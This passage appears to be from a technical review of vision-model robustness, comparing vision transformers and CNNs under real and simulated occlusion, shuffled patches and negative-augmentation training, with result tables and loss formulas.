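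Pinto and colleagues object that training two models the same way can mean training one of them badly. To equalize training, the earlier study trained DeiT-S for 100 epochs instead of 300 and left out some of its augmentation, which lowered its accuracy by about three points. Pinto and colleagues instead used published networks from four families, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, each with the training recipe its developers had chosen. The CNNs were ConvNeXt and BiT, a family of large ResNets, and the transformers were ViT and Swin.

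Pinto and colleagues found that no network was best on every measure. ConvNeXt-XL had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, with 61.1% and 66.0%, and Swin-L was close behind with 59.5% and 64.2%. ViT-L/16 relied least on texture, choosing the shape in 47.2% of the cue-conflict images, compared with 37.0% for ConvNeXt-XL. But Swin-B, at 27.0%, chose the shape less often than ConvNeXt-B. Different networks also came first on how well confidence matched accuracy and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

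In another experiment they joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to tell two classes apart. After training, they replaced one half at random. Replacing the photographs barely affected any network, while replacing the digits brought nearly all of them down to about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. Transformers and CNNs alike had learned the digits, which were easier, and ignored the photographs, even though a transformer can look at the whole image.

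Pinto and colleagues didn't remove patches, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Lee and colleagues' curves. But their results are a reason not to credit attention whenever a transformer wins. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, for example, found that ViT-L/16 beat a large BiT at every level of Cutout masking. It suggested that attention was responsible, partly on the grounds that the ViT has fewer layers, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

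*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) started with CNNs that were less robust than DeiT under distribution shift. It changed elements of their architecture without adding attention, and the resulting CNNs matched or outperformed transformers. This is consistent with the earlier finding that architecture matters more than the training recipe, but it shows that the part of the architecture that matters need not be attention.

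Comparing each network under its own training recipe, as Pinto and colleagues did, suits someone choosing a network for a camera. Finding out what attention contributes requires holding the training fixed, even if that lowers accuracy. Jain's appendix comes closest to this for missing patches, using an old CNN, and Lee's comparison of the original ConvNeXt and Swin comes closest for foreign patches, using a new one. The transformer did better in both comparisons, but in both studies retraining on damaged images gave the CNN most of the tolerance it lacked. The architecture seems to affect how much tolerance a network picks up from ordinary training more than how much it can learn.

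### Pretraining on hidden patches

Some networks now learn to deal with missing patches before they learn any classes. In masked image modelling, the training program hides many of an image's patches, often 60% or more, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the rest. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, it learns to classify labelled images. Researchers developed this method mostly for ViTs, which suit it because they can run on the visible tokens alone.

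In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether masked pretraining makes networks more tolerant of occlusion. They trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without masked pretraining and with and without augmentation that removes parts of the image. Then they hid growing shares of 16-pixel patches and averaged the accuracy over five runs. Masked pretraining and augmentation each made both networks clearly more robust, and masked pretraining helped more.

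The curves still had different shapes. ViT-S kept most of its accuracy until a large share of the patches was missing, while ResNet-50 lost accuracy from the start. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater flexibility of self-attention. The result matches the other retraining experiments, in which training greatly improves the CNN but an older CNN still trails the transformer. But the CNN here is again ResNet-50, so the result can't show whether ConvNeXt would also trail.

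They also explain that simple masking works badly for CNNs because hiding patches at the input disturbs the early layers, which extract local detail. Their method therefore fills the gaps with the image's average colour and adds a learned signal for "missing" at a later layer. The reasoning is much like that behind layer masking, but here the network is also trained with the masks.

A network can lose the tolerance it gained in pretraining when it is fine-tuned. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) compared a network's internal features for full and masked images. Even a model pretrained on reconstruction with a single image produced similar features for both. After fine-tuning, the features were no longer similar, and stronger augmentation raised accuracy slightly without restoring the similarity. This is an extreme case, since pretraining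 normally uses over a million images.

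## Tests with real and simulated occluders, and with human observers

Unlike a grid of black squares, a real occluder (an object that blocks the view, such as a fence or a parked car) has its own shape and texture, stands at a different depth from the target, and often hides one connected part of it. It isn't obvious in advance whether the grid makes recognition harder or easier than a real occluder would. Scattered squares leave some of every part of the object visible, which makes recognition easier, but they also add many edges, which older CNNs handle badly. Lee and colleagues tested pasted, simulated and photographed occluders and found no consistent winner between Swin and ConvNeXt.

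### Objects hidden in ordinary video

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, took their occluded objects from video, where objects naturally pass in front of one another. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), contains about 88,000 images in 23 classes, including parrots, tigers and zebras. They cropped each object from frames in OVIS, an earlier video collection in which each object is labeled as unobstructed, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. No object appears in both the training and the test images.

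All the networks came pre-trained on ImageNet, and the researchers fine-tuned them on unobstructed images only. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give accuracy on unobstructed images over which the researchers drew boxes, either black or filled with zebra stripes.

| Network | Unobstructed | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden | Over half, black box | Over half, zebra box |
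|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 40.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 57.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 65.9 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 15.6 |
| DeiT-B | 86.2 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 74.8 | 35.9 |
| Swin-B | 89.1 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 78.5 | 76.2 |

Swin-B and DeiT-B beat the CNNs at both levels of real occlusion, but they also beat them on unobstructed images. Swin-B led ResNet-50 by 9.8 points on unobstructed images, by 10.0 with up to half of the object hidden, and by 12.6 with more than half hidden. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that every network's accuracy falls at about the same rate, so none of them has an advantage specific to occlusion. Swin-B did keep a larger share of its original accuracy with more than half of the object hidden, two-thirds compared with 59% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 did much worse in PatchDrop, where its accuracy fell to chance with half the patches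 removed.

Not all ViTs shared this lead. The plain ViT-B was slightly less accurate than ResNeXt-50, a refinement of ResNet-50, at every level. Swin-B has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, and the study includes no recent CNN such as ConvNeXt, so its results don't separate the effect of attention from that of size.

Kassaw and colleagues also tested whether artificial occluders could replace real ones. They ranked 14 combinations of network and training method under real occluders and five synthetic kinds: white, black, noise-filled and zebra-striped boxes, and pasted objects. A Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings agree more than random ones would, gave p-values below 10⁻⁸. They concluded that synthetic occlusion is a reasonable substitute for comparing models.

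That conclusion overstates how well the boxes substitute for real occluders. The test rejects only the hypothesis that all the rankings are random, and a few networks that always rank near the top or bottom are enough to reject it. ViT-B ranked eighth of 14 when real occluders hid up to half of the object, but last with every synthetic occluder. DeiT-B beat ResNet-50 by 10.6 points when real occluders hid more than half of the object, but lost to it behind zebra stripes. With more than half of the object hidden, Swin-B led ResNet-50 by 12.6 points with real occluders and by 24.5 with black boxes. Part of the discrepancy may come from the images, since the boxes were added to unobstructed images, while the real occluders appear in different images that may be harder for other reasons. Even so, anyone who tested only with black boxes would greatly overestimate Swin-B's lead behind real occluders.

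### How people compare

Qin and colleagues judged by eye that people can't recognise most of the shuffled photographs. Kassaw and colleagues ran an experiment with occluded objects. Twenty people each classified 200 of 552 images, so about seven people saw each image. The set had eight images per class at each level of occlusion. Participants answered a series of increasingly specific questions, starting with broad ones such as whether the picture showed an animal, instead of choosing from 23 names at once. The researchers left out the two people who did worst compared with others who had seen the same images.

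| Observer | Unobstructed | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B, Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| DeiT-B, CutMix | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 |

The best transformer, Swin-B, came within three points of people at both levels of occlusion, while ResNet-50 trailed them by 17 and 21 points. Each level has only 184 images, so a network's score has a standard error of about three points, and the order of people and Swin-B isn't certain. The choice of images may also have helped the networks, because the researchers set their filters for blur and small size so that the best networks would score about 90% on unobstructed images. But people don't seem to have lost points by forgetting fine distinctions between classes, since the gap hardly changed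 when Kassaw and colleagues merged similar classes, such as bird and parrot.

### Fences, rain and snow

People outperform the models by more when the target shows through gaps in the occluder, as with a fence or leaves. Kassaw and colleagues call such occluders diffuse. They measure diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that belong to the visible picture. A solid box scores close to zero, and isolated dots score high.

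Five people each labelled 50 images in each of two experiments. In one, solid grey boxes, right-angled grids or slanting lines covered the objects. In the other, the objects were behind regular patterns of squares, from 1 to 16 pixels wide. Swin did nearly as well as the people with solid boxes and 16-pixel squares. Lines and grids widened the gap by roughly nine points at the heaviest coverage. Squares of 4 pixels or less also widened it.

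The likely reason is that small occluders leave almost no patch intact, which also hurt ViT-B when PatchDrop used 8-pixel squares. Attention maps from ViT-B fit this explanation. The network attends strongly to visible regions when the squares are large, and less strongly as the squares shrink below the size of its patches.

Kassaw and colleagues also write that diffuse occlusion harms CNNs most, but these two experiments compare only Swin with people. Better evidence on CNNs comes from *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, which used about 50 photographs of each of 18 kinds of vehicle. The experimenters covered from 0% to 100% of each image in mid-grey, in steps of 5%, using five patterns:

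- Slide hides the picture from left to right, as if the vehicle were coming out from behind a building.
- Bars places six vertical bars across the picture.
- Grid blanks random cells of a 10 by 10 grid.
- Rain draws near-vertical streaks.
- Snow scatters dots 1 to 3 pixels across.

The study summarises each curve by its normalised area:

NAUC = (average accuracy over all levels of cover) / (accuracy with no cover)

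The table compares three of the original CLIP models, which chose among the vehicle names without training on the vehicle photographs. RN50x4 (an enlarged ResNet-50) and ViT-B/16 each classified 34.8% of the uncovered images correctly, and ViT-B/32 classified 31.0% correctly. Guessing would give 5.6%.

| Network | Slide | Bars | Grid | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 32.6 | 38.2 |
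| ViT-B/32 | 75.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 50.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 60.0 |

ViT-B/16 leads the CNN by less than three points when the cover is one connected block, and by about 22 when it is simulated rain or snow. As coverage increases, such small dots soon touch nearly every 16-pixel patch, so the lead can't depend on intact patches. A transformer can evidently be worse than people at recognizing objects through scattered cover and still be much better than a ResNet. The study attributes the lead to image-wide attention, but the only CNN tested is a ResNet, so the weakness may again be specific to older CNNs. Grey dots are also only a rough model of real snow.

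### A block sliding across the view

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, compared Swin with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. They used five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had nearly the same number of weights, needed nearly the same amount of computation, and scored within a point of each other on ImageNet. The team placed 92 computer-modelled objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting and rendered 272,000 images, varying the object's size, pose, viewpoint or occlusion. In the occlusion scenes, a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block moves from left to right between the camera and the object.

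A network trained on photographs may fail on a rendered object even with a clear view. Ruiz and colleagues therefore counted only the scenes that a network had classified correctly without the occluder. For each position x of the occluder they computed

conserved share(x) = (scenes correct without the occluder and with it at x) / (scenes correct without it)

An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top five, partly because the table under the object also belongs to an ImageNet class.

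Both kinds of network lost accuracy steeply as the occluder approached the centre. Swin kept slightly more of its correct answers at many positions, and where the occluder covered the most, every Swin model outperformed its paired ConvNeXt. When Ruiz and colleagues ran PatchDrop on the same pairs, Swin's lead was again slight below 50% information loss but much larger above it.

On raw accuracy, averaged over all the simulated scenes, ConvNeXt instead beat Swin in every pair, by 2.3 to 7.1 points. It was also generally more robust to changes in size and viewpoint. This probably explains why ConvNeXt also did better in Lee and colleagues' test on NVD, the dataset made from these scenes. They scored all the occluded scenes, including those that a network would have got wrong with a clear view. But the conserved share is biased too. Swin recognises fewer of the rendered objects to begin with,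 so the ones that count towards its score are probably easier, which could make it seem more robust to occlusion than it is.

Ruiz and colleagues also measured how often a prediction stayed the same, whether right or wrong, and Swin's advantage in stability was larger by this measure. Adding a red die to the scene sometimes turned a wrong answer from ConvNeXt into a right one. They infer that ConvNeXt gives more weight to whatever is near the object. In their supplement, they report that Swin V2, a later version of Swin, behaves almost identically to the original under occlusion, but also that it is less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

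### What the occluder looks like

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, changed the surface of the occluder while keeping its outline. They laid irregular masks over photographs of 196 types of car and filled the masks with plain grey, foliage, smoke or rubble. They tested a ViT-B/14 pre-trained without labels using DINOv2. The visible parts of the car were the same in every version, yet foliage and rubble lowered accuracy far more than grey did. Smoke did less harm than foliage or rubble. The network's attention stayed on the car when the occluder was grey but often drifted to the occluder when it was foliage or rubble. A test with uniform squares therefore underestimates how much real vegetation can lower a ViT's accuracy.

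Their remedy makes a natural occluder look like an artificial one. The system compares a test image with photographs of unobstructed cars, treats unfamiliar regions as occluders and paints them grey. It also uses the average unfamiliarity to estimate how much of the image is covered, and chooses among several copies of the network based on that estimate. Each copy was fine-tuned on images with random grey cover, from none up to a maximum that differed between copies. Each did best when the cover in the test was close to its maximum.

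Gijzen and colleagues measured success by the area under the accuracy curve as cover increased. The full system scored 23.7 points higher than a network fine-tuned on clear images, and 18.5 higher than one fine-tuned on images with foliage. Painting the occluder grey and choosing a suitable copy of the network each contributed. So even a ViT with large-scale pre-training benefits from training on images with the right amount of cover. However, the detector has trouble when cover is heavy. At 80% cover, it scored 58 at separating rubble from the rest of the image, where guessing would score 50. The experiment didn't include a CNN, so it doesn't show whether such training would help a CNN more or less than a ViT.

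The colour of an occluder also affects recognition, and does so differently for people and older CNNs. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew stripes across 80 ImageNet photographs in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene. In each trial, a participant saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds and then a clear one, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object. The 165 people in the final analysis were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Among the striped versions, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant.

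The classical CNNs (ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet) showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. ViT, like people, did slightly worse with scene colours, while Swin resembled the CNNs. ViT-B/16 classified 71 of the 80 photographs correctly in every condition, while ResNet-101 did so for only 18. King and colleagues used published networks without matching their size or training, so the results don't isolate the effect of attention. The network scores also can't be compared with the human scores, because a person who guessed would be right half the time, while a network had to choose among 1,000 classes. The colour effect does support the earlier finding that black is an unusually harmful filler for a classical CNN.

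### Small training sets and different recipes

The transformers in these comparisons were all trained on ImageNet or a larger dataset. King and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with images 64 pixels wide. ResNet-18 reached 65.5% accuracy on clear images and the ViT reached 42.5%. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) notes that CNNs commonly lead when training data are limited. When the researchers covered part of each test image with a 16-pixel square in one of the image's own colours, accuracy fell to 61.6% for ResNet-18 and 39.0% for the ViT. The ViT lost 8% of its original accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 6%, so there is no sign of the transformers' usual advantage. The test was mild, since the square covers at most a sixteenth of the image.

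Training with one filler again helped little with another. After training with black squares, ResNet-18 scored 62.3% on the images with coloured squares, an improvement of less than one percentage point. After training with coloured squares, it scored 65.7%. The ViT improved only after training with coloured squares, to 41.3%.

Training also matters among large transformers. In the vehicle study, a CLIP-style ViT-L trained with PE-Core had an average NAUC of 71.8%, compared with 65.1% for a ViT-L of about the same size trained with CLIPA. The training method may not account for the whole gap because, judging by the model names, the PE-Core model also took larger images, 336 pixels wide instead of 224.

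Without training on the vehicles, the CLIPA model scored 55.6% on clear images and had a NAUC of 54.0% under snow. Training only its final classifier raised clear-image accuracy to 84.0% but lowered the NAUC to 36.0%. Much of that drop comes from dividing by a higher clear-image score. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy under snow of about 30% in both cases. Accuracy did fall at some snow levels, such as from 49.1% to 43.1% with 30% snow. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the average under snow to about 42%.

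These experiments support a ViT advantage mainly for well-trained transformers over ResNets, and most clearly when the occlusion is scattered. The advantage is smaller when a single solid object blocks the view or when the CNN is a ConvNeXt, and it was absent on Tiny-ImageNet. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also cautions that the advantage can depend strongly on architecture and training recipe. The original PatchDrop comparison with ResNet-50 is close to the most favourable case for a ViT, so it is a poor guide to how much a transformer would gain over a modern CNN on an image such as a car half hidden by a hedge.

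## Training on shuffled patches: are the surviving features robust?

Qin and colleagues argue in four steps that the features which survive shuffling make ViTs less robust:

1. Normally trained ViTs still classify many images correctly after shuffling, rotation or infill has destroyed the overall structure.
2. The features that survive are enough for high accuracy on ordinary test images.
3. A network that has to work from those features alone loses much of its accuracy under distribution shift.
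4. Normally trained ViTs rely heavily on the same features, and this limits their robustness.

The first claim comes from testing trained networks. Qin and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 on altered images for the second and third. They inferred the fourth from the others and later tried to confirm it by training ViTs not to use these features.

### Training only on altered images

In each run, the researchers applied one alteration (shuffling, rotating or infilling) to every training image and kept the original label. They reused the baseline's training settings and tested the networks on unaltered images from ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

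Training on shuffled patches still gave 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about 5 points below the baseline. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, accuracy fell 17 points, a loss of close to half of the baseline's accuracy. Training on rotated or infilled images also lowered ordinary accuracy slightly and accuracy under distribution shift much more. Qin and colleagues call the surviving features "useful but non-robust". They trained several networks for each alteration, with different piece sizes or replacement rates. Their chart labels only the largest drop, so the 5-point and 17-point drops may come from different networks.

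Of shuffling, rotation and infilling, only shuffling removes the layout of the picture. A network trained on rotated images can still learn roughly how an object is laid out, and one trained on infilled images can learn from whatever lies near the border.

To find out what kind of features survive, the researchers tested the retrained networks on cue-conflict images. They counted only the images that a network assigned to the class of either the shape or the texture:

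texture share = texture answers / (texture answers + shape answers)

The largest rise in texture share for each alteration ranged from 4.9 to 31.1 points. Qin and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features overlap with texture bias.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texture share rises whenever shape answers become rarer, even if the network gets no better at recognising texture. A network trained only on shuffled images has had little chance to learn overall shape, so a rise was almost inevitable. The share also varies a lot among ViTs trained on intact images. It was 71.7% for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone and 57.5% for one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with stronger augmentation.

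The local features that survive shuffling may include shape as well as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured accuracy class by class under two kinds of damage. On average, accuracy on a class fell to 24% of its original level when the patches were shuffled, and to 62% when a filter smoothed away the texture. The study concludes that 88% of the classes depend more on local shape, such as the outline of a part, than on texture. This comparison depends on how strong each kind of damage was, and it concerns CNNs. But a large patch of a shuffled image can preserve both local shape and texture, so a ViT that recognises the image may be using either.

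### Does an ordinary ViT depend on these features?

A network that never sees an intact image can't learn how the parts of an object fit together. Its failure on ImageNet-R shows that the features that survive shuffling are not enough to recognize renditions. An ordinary ViT may have learned to use the arrangement of parts as well, so this result doesn't show how much it depends on those features.

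The 17-point gap on ImageNet-R suggests that the baseline learned something from intact images that helps it with renditions. If it had relied only on the features that survive shuffling, the two networks should have scored about the same. The baseline might do better still if it relied less on local features, but we can't determine that from this experiment.

The shuffled network may not be unusually fragile for its accuracy. The 5-point drop implies a baseline of about 84%, which matches the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. If that was the baseline, the shuffled network must have scored around 17% to 21% on ImageNet-R. An ordinary ViT-B/16 trained only on intact ImageNet images has similar scores, 77.6% on ImageNet and 20.3% on ImageNet-R. But it was trained on about a tenth as many images, so it isn't a clean control. A better control would be a network trained on the same intact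 images as the baseline but stopped when its ImageNet accuracy reached 79.1%.

While studying a different remedy, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran something close to this control. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, they trained a ViT-B without position embeddings on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Because such a network ignores the order of its patches, training it on intact images amounts to training it on images with all their 16-pixel patches shuffled.

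The table compares it with an ordinary ViT-B and with ViT-S, a smaller network that has position embeddings. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 classes. The last column is the mean corruption error (mCE), which summarises ImageNet-C. For each type of corruption c, researchers divide the network's error rate by that of AlexNet, and then they average the ratios:

mCE = 100 × average over c of (E_c / E_c for AlexNet)

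A lower value is better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.7 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 16.9 | 53.5 |
| ViT-B, no position embeddings | 76.5 | 28.3 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 70.0 |
| ViT-S | 75.2 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 62.0 |

Without position embeddings, ViT-B lost 3% of its accuracy on ImageNet, 26% on ImageNet-R and 47% on the sketches. Lower general accuracy can't explain the two larger losses, because ViT-S was even less accurate on ImageNet but beat ViT-B without position embeddings by 6 points on ImageNet-R and 8 on the sketches. This supports Qin's claim that patch content alone is enough for ordinary photographs but not for drawings.

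It also shows that an ordinary ViT-B uses the arrangement of patches, which helps it far more on drawings than on photographs. On ImageNet-A, the order-blind ViT-B did better than ViT-S, so arrangement doesn't help equally under every kind of distribution shift.

### Making each patch less informative

Mao and colleagues agree with Qin that ViTs trained on ImageNet rely too much on local texture. They suspect the cause is the input layer, which computes each patch token from 768 pixel values. A token can carry so much detail that the network can fit its training images from individual patches without learning much about how the patches relate.

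Their remedy represents each patch by an entry in a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 vectors. A separately trained encoder computes a vector e for the patch and picks the closest entry:

z = the k that minimises ‖e − V_k‖

where V_k is the k-th entry. Choosing one of 1,024 entries conveys at most 10 bits, so a single discrete token reveals little about fine texture. When the researchers turned the codes back into pictures, the objects kept their shape but the decoder invented some of the local detail. The full method joins the discrete token to an ordinary pixel token, and a variant uses the discrete token alone.

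| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.7 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 16.9 | 53.5 |
| Discrete tokens only | 78.7 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 14.8 | 55.2 |
| Discrete and pixel tokens | 79.5 | 44.8 | 34.6 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| Both, no position embeddings | 56.3 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 89.8 |

With discrete tokens alone, accuracy rose by more than 10 points on both ImageNet-R and the sketches and stayed the same on ImageNet. The full method relied much more on position than the ordinary ViT-B did. Without position embeddings, it lost 29% of its ImageNet accuracy, while the ViT-B lost 3%. The full method classified cue-conflict images by shape 62% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinary ViT, 20% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

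Mao and colleagues trained on intact images throughout and made only the local detail harder to use, and robustness to drawings improved. This is better evidence for Qin's last claim than the shuffle training is, because there would have been less to gain if ordinary ViTs had not relied on that detail.

Other explanations remain possible, since a codebook also discards small disturbances such as noise. But if this were the main benefit, the gains should have been largest on ImageNet-C, where the version with only discrete tokens did slightly worse than the ordinary ViT-B. The encoder processes the whole image, so it could also help by supplying information about the rest of the image. When Mao and colleagues tested this by replacing the discrete tokens with continuous features from a CNN, the benefit disappeared and shape choices fell to about 30%.

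Adding pixel tokens back lowered accuracy on the drawings but raised it on ImageNet-A and reduced the corruption error. The same local detail can thus lower a network's accuracy on sketches and raise it on unusual photographs, which makes it harder to label a feature as non-robust in general.

### ViTs trained without reliable texture

Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models on Stylized ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the class. If reliance on local texture makes ViTs fragile, these models should be more robust than ordinary DeiT models. On cue-conflict images, the tiny model chose the shape 87% of the time and the small one 93%, close to the human figure. However, they tolerated shuffling less well than ordinary DeiT models, though they still coped well with missing patches.

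By Qin's reasoning they ought to do well under distribution shift, but their corruption errors were much higher:

| Network | mCE, trained on ImageNet | mCE, trained on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 71.1 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-S | 54.6 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Naseer and colleagues infer that training for a stronger shape bias makes both kinds of network more vulnerable to corruption. However, the ordinary DeiT models were trained with heavy augmentation and the stylised ones with none, which could account for the whole gap between them. In Mao's experiments, replacing the original training recipe with stronger augmentation and regularisation lowered a ViT-B's mCE from 88.7 to 53.5, a larger difference than the gap for either DeiT model. Both ResNet-50 models were trained without augmentation, and their errors were nearly equal.

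The stylised DeiT models also did poorly on ordinary photographs, with 40.5% accuracy for the tiny model and 52.5% for the small one. A network that misclassifies half of clean images will have a high corruption error whatever features it uses. The right comparison would be a DeiT trained on ordinary ImageNet without augmentation, preferably tested on drawings as well as corrupted images.

These models show that a ViT can tolerate missing patches without tolerating shuffled ones. Qin's objection to features that survive shuffling therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the features that help a ViT recognise a partly hidden object.

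In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues gave DeiT an extra output token, the shape token, and trained that token to imitate a ResNet-50 that had learned from stylised images. In the small model, the shape token classified 67.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and had a shape bias of 47%, compared with 75.3% and 39% for the class token. In the tiny model, the two tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. A single ViT can therefore compute features with different mixtures of shape and texture. This is another reason not to infer from a ViT's success on shuffled images that it has learned only features that survive shuffling.

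### The same pieces, two different animals

Shuffling tests how well a network performs without the correct arrangement of parts. Testing whether it can use the arrangement requires images in which the arrangement determines the answer. Psychologists call this kind of information configural. A rabbit's ears may be enough to identify it, but its configural shape depends on how the ears, head and body fit together. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) cites earlier evidence that ViTs fail to capture configural shape, and proposes focusing attention within objects to help them capture it.

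Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built a test from pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. To make each pair, an image generator started from random noise and removed it in steps. At each step it estimated the noise twice, once for a wolf in the first order and once for an elephant in the second. It then rearranged the second estimate into the first order and combined the two estimates, so that the pieces gradually came to suit both animals.

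The set has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Guessing would give 1/81, or 1.2%. A network that ignored order altogether would give both pictures nearly the same answer and could hardly score at all. (The two pictures differ slightly at the edges, because the researchers cropped 16 pixels from each side.)

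| Network | Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.8 |

The ViT trained on labels solved 17 pairs and ResNet-50 solved 12, too small a difference to rank them. But the ViT solved 39 fewer pairs than SigLIP, even though the two have the same basic architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). So neither patches nor attention prevents a ViT from using arrangement, and training seems to determine how much it does. Qin's ViTs were trained on labels, so their behaviour may not predict well how newer ViTs trained on captions or by DINOv2's method behave.

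Doshi and colleagues also restricted the networks' attention, one layer at a time, so that each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, or only to patches farther away. Confining DINOv2 to near neighbours in its middle layers sharply lowered its score, while confining it to distant patches made little difference. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches. These results are direct evidence that DINOv2 solves the anagrams by relating distant parts of the picture.

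The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the pictures look like paintings. Large web collections probably include many paintings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so a label-trained ViT may miss some animals just because of the style. Testing the networks on ordinary paintings of the same animals, made by the same generator, would show how much of the gap comes from style. A comparison of internal features suggests that style doesn't explain all of it, at least for ResNet-50. Up to the last layer, ResNet-50's features were more similar for two different animals made from the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP's later layers, the reverse was true.

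Training on stylised images raised shape bias considerably but barely changed the configural shape score. Adversarial training also barely changed that score. A network can apparently rely more on shape and less on texture without getting better at combining distant parts. This may partly explain why shape bias has been such an inconsistent guide to robustness.

Across the 86 networks in the study, the configural shape score correlated with robustness to noise at 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. This fits Qin's view that networks which use overall structure are more robust. But the highest-scoring networks were also trained on much larger and more varied image collections, which could improve both the use of arrangement and the resistance to noise without one causing the other.

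## Negative augmentation: training against the surviving features

If ViTs are fragile because they rely on features that survive shuffling, training them to rely less on those features should make them more robust. Qin and colleagues tested this with negative augmentation. They trained ViTs on intact photographs as usual, but paired each photograph with a shuffled, rotated or infilled copy and added a loss that discouraged the network from responding to both in the same way. Accuracy under distribution shift rose, usually by about one percentage point or less.

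### One training step

The researchers pre-trained each network on images 224 pixels wide and then fine-tuned it on images 384 pixels wide. A step in either stage goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled images, 4,096 in pre-training or 512 in fine-tuning.
2. It makes one altered copy of each image. Every copy in a run has the same kind of alteration.
3. It passes the intact images through the network and computes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the batch.
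4. It passes the copies through the same network and computes a second loss on them.
5. It multiplies the second loss by a constant λ, adds it to the first, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total:

L = L_intact + λ L_copy

Qin and colleagues tried λ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and kept the value that did best on held-out images, which was usually 1.5.

The method relies on the copy no longer showing a recognisable object, but the settings don't guarantee this. Shuffling cuts the image into 49 pieces in pre-training, each 32 pixels wide, but only 36 in fine-tuning, each 64 pixels wide. A small bird could fit inside one of the larger pieces. Infill overwrites only 31% of the image in pre-training and 38% in fine-tuning. When the object is still recognisable, the loss penalises a correct answer that the image supports.

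### Three losses for the altered copy

The uniform loss trains the network to give every class the same probability when it sees a copy. With K classes and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K, the loss on one copy is

L_uniform = −(1/K) Σ ln p_k

Suppose there are three classes, dog, cat and bird, and the network gives a shuffled dog the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The loss is −(ln 0.98 + ln 0.01 + ln 0.01)/3, or about 3.08. If the network gives each class one third, the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the lowest possible value. Giving "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would also give a loss of 3.08, so this loss discourages any confident answer, including a wrong one.

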